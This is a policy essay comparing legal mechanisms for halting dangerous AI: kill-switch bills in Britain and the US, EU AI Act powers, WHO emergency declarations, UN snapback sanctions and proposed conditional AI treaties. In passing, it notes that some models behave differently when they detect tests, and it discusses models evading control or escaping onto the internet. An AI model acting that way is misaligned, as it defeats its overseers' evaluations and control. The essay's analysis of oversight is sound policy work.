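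Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, revived the clause there. His version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), also covers companies that provide AI on a substantial scale and allows prison terms of up to two years for failing to make the required preparations. A new subsection on penalties shifted the numbering, so the passage giving companies notice and access to the High Court now refers to the wrong subsection. A judge could probably work out what Clement-Jones meant, but it is better to find a mistake in the company's protections before an emergency, and one purpose of slow legislation is to find such mistakes.

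The government has since focused on investigating AI incidents and preparing to respond to them. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on October 12, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) announced work on a plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. Narayan also said ministers were considering how to get companies to report near misses, but announced no shutdown power. On October 19 the government tabled its own amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the amendment as a way to understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations and consultation to follow.

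Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that the clause would go much further, giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, make them run tests and penalize those that refuse. Smith complained that the government had introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, which probably left a single day for real scrutiny. If that is right, Parliament had little chance to do the early, calm thinking that is supposed to justify pre-authorization.

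### Powers that respond to risk

The EU AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission act without waiting for an incident. Article 93 allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate," to request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the timetable in the 2024 text, the Commission could start using these powers on August 2, 2026, about seven weeks after the June order.

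Article 90 of the Act also lets a scientific panel of outside experts send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The Commission can then demand documents and evaluate the model, but it does not have to act. It may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider and issue a decision that makes the provider's promises binding. Anthropic made its June promises to the US government through a private negotiation with no such procedure.

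This power could have been used against the June flaw, because a well-founded suspicion is enough to start the process. It fits the July incident less well, since the Act generally does not cover testing and development before a model goes on the market. It is also slower, because a provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, though the Commission can waive this in urgent cases. The phrase "necessary and appropriate" is broad enough to bring Article 93 close to a standing delegation, but how close depends largely on how strictly the EU's courts interpret it. Under the Act, measures have no automatic end date and do not require a vote of the European Parliament.

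The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is the most elaborate attempt to write a power based on risk. The House text of July 22 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." Trahan told Nextgov/FCW that the attack on Hugging Face could be the first in a series of escalating accidents (*Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026).

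A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm the model contributes to in certain ways, such as by helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading control. Licensed private inspectors would have to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. The EU's scientific panel can similarly send an alert.

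The emergency power is limited to "imminent" catastrophic risks, but Obernolte and Trahan define these as "present or impending" ones. A risk can be present today even if the disaster would not come for years, so an official could use the power against a grave danger that leaves Congress plenty of time to act. Requiring that the harm itself be likely within days or weeks would prevent this.

Obernolte and Trahan are much stricter about procedure. The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, but must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem unless there is no time. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order requires written findings and lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it with new findings based on the facts at that point. Every order must state what would cause the Secretary to lift it. The congressional committees receive a copy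 within three days, and the public can read final orders with sensitive parts removed.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Homeland Security Secretary | Secretary of State, if regulations confer the power | European Commission | Commerce Secretary |
| On what trigger? | One of four incidents, outside testing | A compromise involving AI that poses a catastrophic risk | Action is "necessary and appropriate" | An imminent catastrophic risk |
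| For how long? | No limit | No limit | No limit | 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods |
| What does the legislature get? | A report, with no deadline | A report within seven days, then a debate | No required role | A copy within three days |
| Would it cover the June flaw? | No | No | Probably | If the expected harm is large enough |
| Would it cover the July incident? | Doubtful | Probably not | Only in part | If the expected harm is large enough |

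The June dispute would have gone differently under the FRONTIER Act. A company can ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the Secretary must then hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. Sacks's claim that Fable could work as a cyber weapon might have met the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, but the few minor, already known vulnerabilities that Anthropic described would not have. Lutnick would have had to commit to one account of the danger and defend it, though the Secretary could have chosen the hearing officer.

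The courts, however, would have had an even smaller role than they did in June. Apart from constitutional challenges, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, so a Secretary could impose a halt as long as the June one, let it lapse and never have to defend it before a judge. Lieu's draft is better on this point because it lets a company go to the appeals court immediately.

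Obernolte and Trahan also tried to stop officials from relying on older laws. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only under their bill, and a company could sue to block any other attempt. This would have made the June letter much harder to defend, though an official could still give a different reason, such as espionage, or no reason at all. The clause would also seem to conflict with Lieu and Moran's bill, because it disallows any other power that does not expressly refer to it. If Congress passed both bills as drafted, companies might be able to use the clause to resist a Homeland Security order.

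### Objections to a government switch

Attackers could exploit a shutdown mechanism by forging an order, or breaking into the channel that carries it, to take down a system on which hospitals or banks rely. MPs described a similar danger from imported Chinese electronics during the June 16 debate, and the chair of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy told the House that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of Chinese buses. Sobel's clause would require secure communication channels and regular exercises. Lieu's draft would have the Secretary consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and suggests moving essential services to a backup or an older model.

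For AI models that companies run on their own servers, the added danger is probably modest. Anthropic turned off two models in an evening, though no law required an off switch. Data centers are harder because one building may serve thousands of customers who have nothing to do with the dangerous system. Cutting off a single model is safer than closing the building, but Sobel's clause does not require ministers to try the safer step first.

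Ministers might also misuse the power. Lieu's draft would require companies to be able to suspend any user whom the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service, and an order following a covered incident could include such suspensions. A government could use this against a critic or a rival's customer, and the main obstacle would be the proportionality requirement. Suspicion about the motives behind the June order shows how quickly people can lose trust, even when the danger may be real.

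Lieu's case for the bill is partly an answer to this worry. In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, he said the federal government needed "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models." The June order supports him to some extent, since the government had no law for AI and took two models offline under a law with fewer safeguards. But a clear process restrains officials only if they have to use it, and Lieu's draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act on this point because it leaves the export statute available.

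A national switch may also have little effect on models abroad. Britain has no domestic developer of frontier general-purpose models, as Smith observes, and relies on American and Chinese ones. Closing a data center in London would not stop a model running in Virginia. Clement-Jones's version has a wider formal scope because it covers any AI widely available in Britain, but a British minister would still need the foreign company to obey. Mark Boost, head of the British cloud provider Civo, welcomed the Lords proposals in ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security* (2026) but warned of obstacles. His company would gain if British firms relied less on foreign technology, but they do depend on it.

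Sobel replies that Britain cannot be truly sovereign while it is "helpless to act" in an AI emergency on its own soil. This is a fair defense of a limited power, because a government that can protect its own hospitals from a system running in Britain is better off than one that cannot, even if the same system keeps running elsewhere. Wider powers may delay access to new models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulation and fears that wider powers over foreign companies would make the delays worse.

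The United States has more leverage because many of the leading developers are American. But Lieu's draft depends on a company offering the model through a hosted service or something similar. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a model's weights and people in Ohio run copies on their own machines, the Secretary has no such company to order.

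## The World Health Organization's power to declare an emergency

National shutdown laws have little force abroad, and no international official can declare an AI emergency. In public health, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, can declare a "public health emergency of international concern." This power comes from the International Health Regulations (2005), which took effect in 2007 and bind nearly every country. Directors-General have used it nine times, most recently in May 2026.

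### How the alarm works

The process normally starts with a national government. When its health officials learn of an outbreak, they ask whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade. If they answer yes to at least two of these questions, they must notify WHO within 24 hours. They must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza, whatever the answers. WHO can also follow up reports from people outside government.

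The Director-General then usually convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts chosen for that outbreak. The committee advises on whether the outbreak meets the legal definition of an emergency, which is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General must consider the advice but makes the decision alone.

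After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations on matters such as screening travelers and isolating patients. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines these as "non-binding advice." The recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. The emergency has no fixed end, and the one declared over polio in May 2014 is still in effect.

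This is a triggered power, but the trigger is loose because much depends on what the Director-General considers extraordinary. The power is also weak, because governments face no penalty for ignoring WHO's recommendations. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would fine a company that defied an order.

### A week lost in January 2020, and then a month

The Emergency Committee first met about the new coronavirus on January 22, 2020, and split almost evenly, according to its chair, Didier Houssin. The members still disagreed when they met again the next day. Several thought it was too early to declare an emergency, because they had little data and few cases had appeared outside China. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, could have declared one anyway but chose to wait. When the committee reconvened on January 30, nearly all its members favored a declaration, and Tedros made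 it that day. WHO's count of confirmed cases had risen from 581 to 7,818 in that week, though part of the increase came from laboratories confirming earlier infections.

WHO had some reason for caution. In 2009 it declared an emergency over swine flu when only three countries had cases, and critics accused it of feeding public fear.

At the request of WHO's member states, Tedros set up the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, chaired by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. In May 2021, the panel concluded that he could have declared the emergency by January 22, 2020. It was harsher about what governments did afterwards, calling February a lost month in which most countries waited to see what would happen. Many acted forcefully only after March 11, when WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic,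 a word that had no legal meaning in the Regulations at the time.

On the Panel's account, the committee's hesitation delayed the declaration by about a week, and many governments then wasted much of the 41 days between the declaration and March 11. Governments might have ignored an earlier declaration just as easily. The Panel still wanted faster warnings, and it recommended that Directors-General act on precaution where warranted, using published criteria, and that WHO be free to release information about dangerous outbreaks without the affected government's approval.

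### Declaring without the committee

In June 2022 the Emergency Committee advised against declaring an emergency over mpox, a viral disease that had spread to more than 40 countries. It met again on July 21 but could not agree. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus reported that nine members had opposed a declaration and six had supported one. He declared the emergency on July 23, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's backing. By then WHO knew of 17,186 cases in 75 countries but fewer than 80 deaths. Opponents on the committee pointed to the low severity and the risk of stigmatizing gay and bisexual men, who made up most of the patients. Tedros thought the disease was spreading in new ways that scientists did not understand well enough.

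The committee is a weak check if one official can overrule nine of its fifteen experts. But experts can also depart from the rules. In April 2019 the committee advised against declaring an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo because it saw "no added benefit," which is not part of the legal definition. Tedros declared one that July, days after the disease reached Goma, a city of about a million people with an international airport. Giving one person the final decision prevents a divided committee from blocking a declaration and makes clear who is responsible.

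Tedros went further in May 2026, when a rare species of Ebola virus, Bundibugyo, broke out in Congo and spread to Uganda. He declared an emergency before any committee had met, which no Director-General had done before, according to his remarks published by WHO (2026). The Regulations allow this if the affected countries agree that there is an emergency. In that case, the Director-General needs the committee's views only on the recommendations. The committee met two days later and supported the declaration. The committee only gives advice, so it could not have authorized the declaration beforehand, though its later support resembles ratification.

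Tedros declared the emergency on thin evidence. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) listed eight confirmed cases in Congo, two in Uganda, and 246 suspected cases. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that many more people were infected than anyone had counted. Tedros treated this uncertainty as a reason to act. He was right about the danger, but the declaration did not contain the outbreak. Six months later, WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 11,613 confirmed cases in Congo, including 5,678 deaths.

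Declarations have often had limited practical effect. Fortune (2026) reported that experts thought the second mpox declaration, in 2024, did little to get tests and medicines to the places that needed them. In its Ebola advice of May 2026, WHO told countries away from the outbreak that "no country should close its borders." Ten days later Uganda, one of the two affected countries, closed its border with Congo.

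### The amendments of 2024

WHO's member states amended the Regulations on June 1, 2024, the last day of that year's World Health Assembly, after negotiations had come close to collapse. Above the existing alarm they added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency." To reach it, an emergency must come from a communicable disease and meet four conditions:

- The disease has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
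- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action involving the whole of government and society.

The phrase "at high risk" lets a Director-General act before the damage is done. An AI law that requires deaths or large losses first would not allow this. Tedros considered the new level for Ebola in May 2026 and decided that the outbreak did not qualify. Many governments reacted to the word "pandemic" in 2020, so a formal alarm that uses it may get more attention. But governments might learn to treat the lower level as a sign that they can wait, and neither level gives WHO the power to compel anyone.

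The amendments bind every country that did not object in time. WHO notified governments on September 19, 2024, and most had until July 19, 2025, to reject the changes or enter reservations. The amendments took effect two months after that deadline. Four countries had until March 2026 because they had rejected an earlier set of amendments that shortened these periods. This procedure avoids years of waiting for national parliaments to approve changes, but a country can acquire new obligations because its government did not respond.

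The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, although it had started the amendment process, according to Burci (2026) in *Introductory note to Int’l Health Regulations (2005)*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the wording vague and broad, and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. warned of propaganda and censorship. Italy and Israel also announced rejections. The United States left WHO in January 2026.

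### Who keeps the final decision

Critics of the Regulations object that an official whom voters did not elect can declare an emergency on early, uncertain evidence, and that people then have to live with restrictions they had no say in. Kennedy's department went further and wrongly claimed that the amendments would allow WHO to order global lockdowns. The recommendations are advice, and the amended text confirms each country's "sovereign right to legislate" on health. Governments imposed the 2020 lockdowns under national laws, such as the British ones that Parliament later had to review. The South Centre (2025), an organization of developing countries, acknowledges the concern about sovereignty but calls the rejections misguided.

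Defenders can also reply that countries agreed to the rules, elect the Director-General through the Assembly and are free to refuse the advice. This answers the claim that WHO has taken over national powers. It is less convincing as evidence of democratic consent, because ministers and diplomats negotiated the rules, a government could accept the amendments by staying silent, and voters in many countries never heard the question debated.

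WHO's influence also depends on how national legislatures write their laws. Under a German law of November 2020, the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, could find that a national epidemic emergency existed if WHO had declared an international one and a dangerous disease threatened to enter the country, but it still had to vote. If a national law instead triggered emergency powers automatically whenever WHO declared an emergency, WHO's Director-General would in effect help decide when those powers took effect.

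The separate Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted on May 20, 2025, requires clearer consent because a country must ratify it to join. At least 60 countries must do so before it takes effect. It also denies WHO authority to impose lockdowns, travel bans or vaccine mandates. Countries cannot start joining until they agree on an annex under which they would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and receive fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

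Negotiators failed to finish the annex for the Assembly of May 2026. In September they still disagreed about basic matters such as which pathogens it should cover, but delegations agreed that they had no reason to rush, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports that one of the Agreement's architects was more concerned about delay. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) quotes the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes describing considerable progress on both access and benefits after two more weeks of talks in November. The target is now the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

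### What carries over to AI

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides the life of a type of AI incident into six phases, modeled on those of an infectious hazard, and matches each phase to policies such as early warning or mandatory reporting. A type of incident can return to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working.

Countries must always report certain diseases, such as smallpox, to WHO, even if no patient has died. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for AI. Three kinds of event would be escalated internationally before anyone has confirmed harm: a model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft or escape of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model. California's SB 53, by contrast, counts the loss of weights as a critical safety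 incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

The first signals of an emergency can be confusing in both public health and AI. WHO received an alert about the 2026 Ebola outbreak on May 5, but the first samples tested negative because the tests detected only a more common species of the virus. Laboratories did not confirm the actual species until May 14. Tests of AI models can likewise miss abilities that their designers did not think to look for. Harm also crosses borders in both fields, and it does so faster with AI because a model that escapes onto the internet can spread without a traveler to carry it.

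Governments and AI companies have similar reasons to hide bad news. A country that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourists, and a developer that reports a serious flaw may lose its product, as Anthropic briefly did in June. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) praises a European code of practice under which reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This rule reduces a company's legal risk but not the risk of a shutdown.

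WHO's approach suggests a partial remedy, because the body that receives the reports cannot close anything. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a very different arrangement for AI, in which companies would promptly notify a government agency that could also coordinate an emergency containment. This is quicker, but companies have more to fear from reporting to an agency that can act against them. Lutnick's June letter likewise combined the warning and the order. Separating them would let an official raise the alarm on weak evidence, since a false alarm would do relatively little harm. The drawback, which the Independent Panel described, is that governments may hear the alarm and do nothing. To avoid that, each country would need to decide beforehand what it will do in the first days after an alarm.

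### Where the comparison breaks down

WHO has to persuade governments to change how millions of people travel, work and care for the sick. By contrast, only a few companies build frontier AI models. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, a government with authority over that developer can order a halt, so advice alone would be a needlessly weak tool. Once copies of the weights are circulating freely, the problem looks more like an epidemic.

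Outsiders also have much less access to evidence about an AI emergency than about an outbreak. A hospital with the right test can identify Ebola, and laboratories in different countries can check each other's results. Nobody outside OpenAI could examine the unreleased model involved in the July attack on Hugging Face without the company's permission. An emergency committee for AI would often have to rely on the company under suspicion or on a government that keeps its evaluation secret, as the US government did in June.

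Unlike a virus, people who want to misuse a model can study a published threshold and stay below it, for example by splitting one large attack into many small ones. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so a reassuring result may be misleading in a way that a negative Ebola test is not. An official deciding whether to declare an AI emergency would therefore need some discretion to account for deception, which would make it harder for the public to check whether the official had used the power properly.

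The lack of agreed measurements may be the most practical obstacle. Epidemiologists can argue about a case count because they roughly agree on what a case is. Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten incidents and variations of them, and found that they worked well for sudden, severe events clearly linked to AI but much less well for slow harms spread across many users. OpenAI estimates how many users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, while Anthropic measures whether conversations could leave people "disempowered." Nobody can add those figures together or use them to tell when a worldwide problem has become an emergency.

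## Treaties that take effect when a condition is met

WHO can raise an alarm, but each government decides how to respond. In 2015 the UN Security Council tried to make the response automatic. Its Resolution 2231 lifted UN sanctions on Iran's nuclear program and set up a "snapback" procedure for restoring them if Iran broke its commitments. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the procedure in August 2025. The resolution works much like a conditional treaty, though it is not one, and unlike any AI treaty it has been tested in a real dispute.

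### How snapback works

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It accepted limits on enriching uranium and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, check its compliance. In return, the UN Security Council ended its earlier sanctions. The negotiators had to plan for the possibility that Iran would cheat, but Russia and China are permanent members of the Council, so either could veto new sanctions.

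The drafters solved this by changing the question that the Council votes on, as Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme*, explain. The procedure has three steps:

1. A country taking part in the deal notifies the Council that it believes there has been "significant non-performance."
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
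3. Unless the Council adopts that resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day.

The sanctions return unless the Council adopts a resolution to keep them away, so they return if that resolution is vetoed or gets too few votes. Russia therefore cannot use its veto to block the sanctions, as it could if imposing them required a resolution. Council diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto."

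### Two attempts to use it

The United States was the first to try to restore UN sanctions on Iran, in August 2020, two years after President Trump had withdrawn it from the nuclear deal. It argued in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and that leaving a non-binding political arrangement could not change this. The governments still in the deal and the Security Council's president disagreed. UN Secretary-General António Guterres declined to proceed because of the uncertainty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). The attempt failed because of the dispute over who was entitled to give notice, before anyone considered what Iran had done.

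By 2025 Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits for six years, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. The snapback procedure was due to expire on October 18. The three European governments offered to extend it if Iran cooperated with inspectors again, dealt with concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. They started the procedure by giving notice on August 28. On September 9 Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo, which Russia praised as real progress. France replied that Iran was still not being open about the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium.

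On September 19, 2025, the Security Council voted on whether to keep sanctions on Iran lifted. Four members voted in favor (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same vote. The sanctions returned on September 27.

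Russia refused to accept this. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," its representative said after the second vote, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records. In October, China, Iran and Russia wrote to the Council that the Europeans had stopped honoring the deal themselves and had not exhausted its procedure for settling disputes. The Europeans had already written in August that they had started that procedure in January 2020 (United Nations, 2025). Both sides had some basis for their claims about the procedure, because the parties had extended its time limit in 2020 without setting a new deadline.

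### What a default toward action can do

Snapback is a default toward action, a rule under which a measure takes effect unless somebody votes to stop it. As its drafters intended, Russia and China could not block the sanctions, which a year later were still freezing Iranian assets abroad and halting arms deals, as the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports.

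The procedure did not ensure that the sanctions were enforced. It also revived a panel of experts to report on violations, but the Council must agree on the panel's members by consensus and never did, so the panel had no members for a year (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). On September 17, 2026, eleven members voted to renew the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the renewal. In October the United States was pushing for a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions instead. The dispute also disrupted other Council business. By August the Council had gone eight months without agreeing on who would lead its committees that year (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*).

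The drafters had reversed the veto for the sanctions but left it in place for almost everything needed to enforce them. They could have avoided part of this problem, for example by letting the Secretary-General's nominees take office unless the Council rejects them. Some sanctions committees have used a similar rule, under which a decision stands unless the members reject it by consensus. But no voting rule could have made Russia or China enforce sanctions they consider void. The sanctions also did not bring the inspectors back, and as of September 2026 the IAEA had been unable to verify Iran's stockpile since the bombing of June 2025.

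The democratic case for the 2025 decision is fairly good, at least among governments. The Council, including Russia and China, had adopted the procedure unanimously, and nine of its fifteen members declined to keep the sanctions lifted. But a default toward action gives the same legal result whether it has broad support or almost none. The sanctions would also have returned if fourteen members had voted to keep them lifted and France alone had vetoed the resolution.

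### If-then commitments at AI companies

In AI, triggers set in advance first spread as company policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described these "if-then commitments" in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if those protections are not ready.

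In Karnofsky's main example, the "tripwire" is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer could release such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get that advice out of it. The developer would also have to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer who could not do both should not even keep the model. Because tests are imprecise, the promise can include a buffer that requires these protections once a model gets close to the tripwire.

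Conditional commitments are attractive because people who disagree about AI can sign the same one. Those who think the triggering capability is close get real protections, while those who think it is decades away expect to do little more than some testing. By the time Karnofsky wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies of this type, and sixteen companies had said they would adopt something similar. Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing development if necessary.

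In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision that critics cited in a statement covered by The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). It still tests its models against capability thresholds. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk, as Zvi Mowshowitz discussed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). At Anthropic, the conditions for action have survived better than the commitment to pause, which was the most demanding action. This is roughly what one would expect, since a company can revise a promise it made alone, and it gives up its lead if it pauses while its rivals continue. A treaty is supposed to fix this by making the rivals pause too.

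### Two designs for a treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would have to include the United States and China. Models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, called the compute threshold, would need oversight. The paper gives no figure for the threshold, which government AI safety institutes would set and revise. Thresholds in the proposals it reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

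Development could continue after a model crossed the threshold, but the model would be audited at intervals approved by the institutes. The institutes or other public bodies would test the model with at least some access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes determined that the model posed an "unacceptable risk," through loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, the member states would have to make sure that development paused. The institutes would in effect order the pause, but only governments could enforce it.

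"Unacceptable" has no numerical definition. The institutes could ask a developer for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level. Scholefield and colleagues point to American nuclear regulation, which aims to keep each reactor's chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year.

The proposal does not specify what happens if an institute finishes its audit unsure, which is probably how most of the hard cases would end. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but a pause follows only if they determine that it does. The treaty would need a default for uncertain cases. A rule modeled on Resolution 2231 would pause the training after 30 days unless the institutes had cleared it.

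*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would, from the start, ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and consider superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, an extinction risk. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could lawfully repeat a training run of that size, though people could keep using existing models.

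Because better methods can make up for less computing power, the agreement would also restrict some research. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement and could change the thresholds. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades.

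If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, the conditional treaty probably lets training continue, while the agreement of Scher and colleagues keeps the ban in place. Critics of conditional treaties object that developers would race to the point of danger and then have to trust one another to stop. An unexpected advance could also make a model dangerous between two audits. These objections are serious if the harm is irreversible. But Scher and colleagues ask countries to give up useful AI immediately because of a danger that many governments do not accept is real. They admit that the political will for this does not exist and that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse.

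A conditional treaty is easier to sign because its burdens are hypothetical, but for the same reason a signature is weaker evidence of what a government will do later. The treaty can work only if states recognize when the condition has been met, accept the judgment of whoever announces it, and still feel bound by the treaty.

### Recognizing the trigger

AI is harder to measure than uranium. Inspectors can weigh a uranium stockpile and test how enriched it is, and the 2015 deal set limits on both. Tests of AI models can give different results when the tester rewords a prompt. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that tests cannot currently provide confident assurance that a system is safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe, but that one that passes may not be dangerous.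 For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a beginner build a weapon.

One option is for a treaty to use a trigger that officials can measure, such as training compute. Compute is fairly easy to monitor because it depends on expensive chips from a few suppliers. But it is a rough guide to danger, and a compute threshold, like the cost threshold in SB 1047, soon goes out of date. Some researchers want to revise compute thresholds every couple of months, but no legislature could ratify treaty changes that often.

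Righetti suggests working backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers and the public, such as a randomized trial of whether a model helps non-experts with the steps of making a weapon. Negotiators could agree on such a trial now, before they know whose model the results will count against. This is probably the best answer, although a trial takes time and covers only dangers already anticipated.

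The Iran case suggests that better measurement would still leave much in dispute. In the Council, France cited IAEA reports that Iran had exceeded every limit in the deal, and Iran denied any breach. But much of the argument was about whether the Europeans were entitled to give notice and had followed the right steps. An AI treaty should therefore be at least as clear about procedure as about capabilities. It should specify, for instance, whether a country that has itself broken the treaty can still invoke it.

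### Whether consent lasts

Russia and China accepted snapback in 2015 and rejected its result ten years later. The United States agreed to the nuclear deal under one president and left under the next. Anthropic dropped a promise it had written itself. These cases suggest that consent given while the burdens are hypothetical may not last once they become real.

The earlier consent still mattered because it gave the other governments a legal basis for restoring the sanctions. Russia and China had agreed to the procedure, so they had to argue that it had not been followed properly. A ratified treaty would be firmer than the 2015 deal, which the United States described as non-binding. But a later government can usually withdraw from a treaty, and in a democracy it might have been elected on a promise to do so.

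Consent also depends on what the other side does. China told the Council that the American withdrawal had deprived Iran of the economic benefits it was promised and left it "no choice" but to cut back its compliance. A country that paused its best model under an AI treaty would similarly want proof that its rivals had paused theirs. Scher and colleagues therefore center their agreement on verification through inspectors, chip tracking and each side's own intelligence work. Scholefield and colleagues favor trade advantages and shared benefits as incentives to join, and cite research finding that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement.

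Snapback was also easier to enforce than an AI treaty would be. France can freeze Iranian assets in Paris whether or not Iran agrees, but a pause in training requires the cooperation of the government whose developers are under suspicion. If China continued a training run at home, other countries could punish it or try to disrupt the work, but a vote would not stop the run. Negotiators could make the automatic consequence a restriction on something other members control, such as sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. Those restrictions could begin by default even if the accused government rejected the finding against it, though they would not stop a run already under way on chips it owned.

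### Letting experts decide

No expert body decided that Iran had broken the deal. The British representative told the Council that the resolution required only that a participant give notice of its belief that Iran had done so. As with WHO's Director-General, a divided committee cannot hold up the response, but here the party judging the case has a stake in it. The arrangement was tolerable partly because only Iran could be sanctioned. If Washington and Beijing could each halt the other's training runs by declaring that it believed the other had broken a deal, each would have a reason to do so whenever it fell behind.

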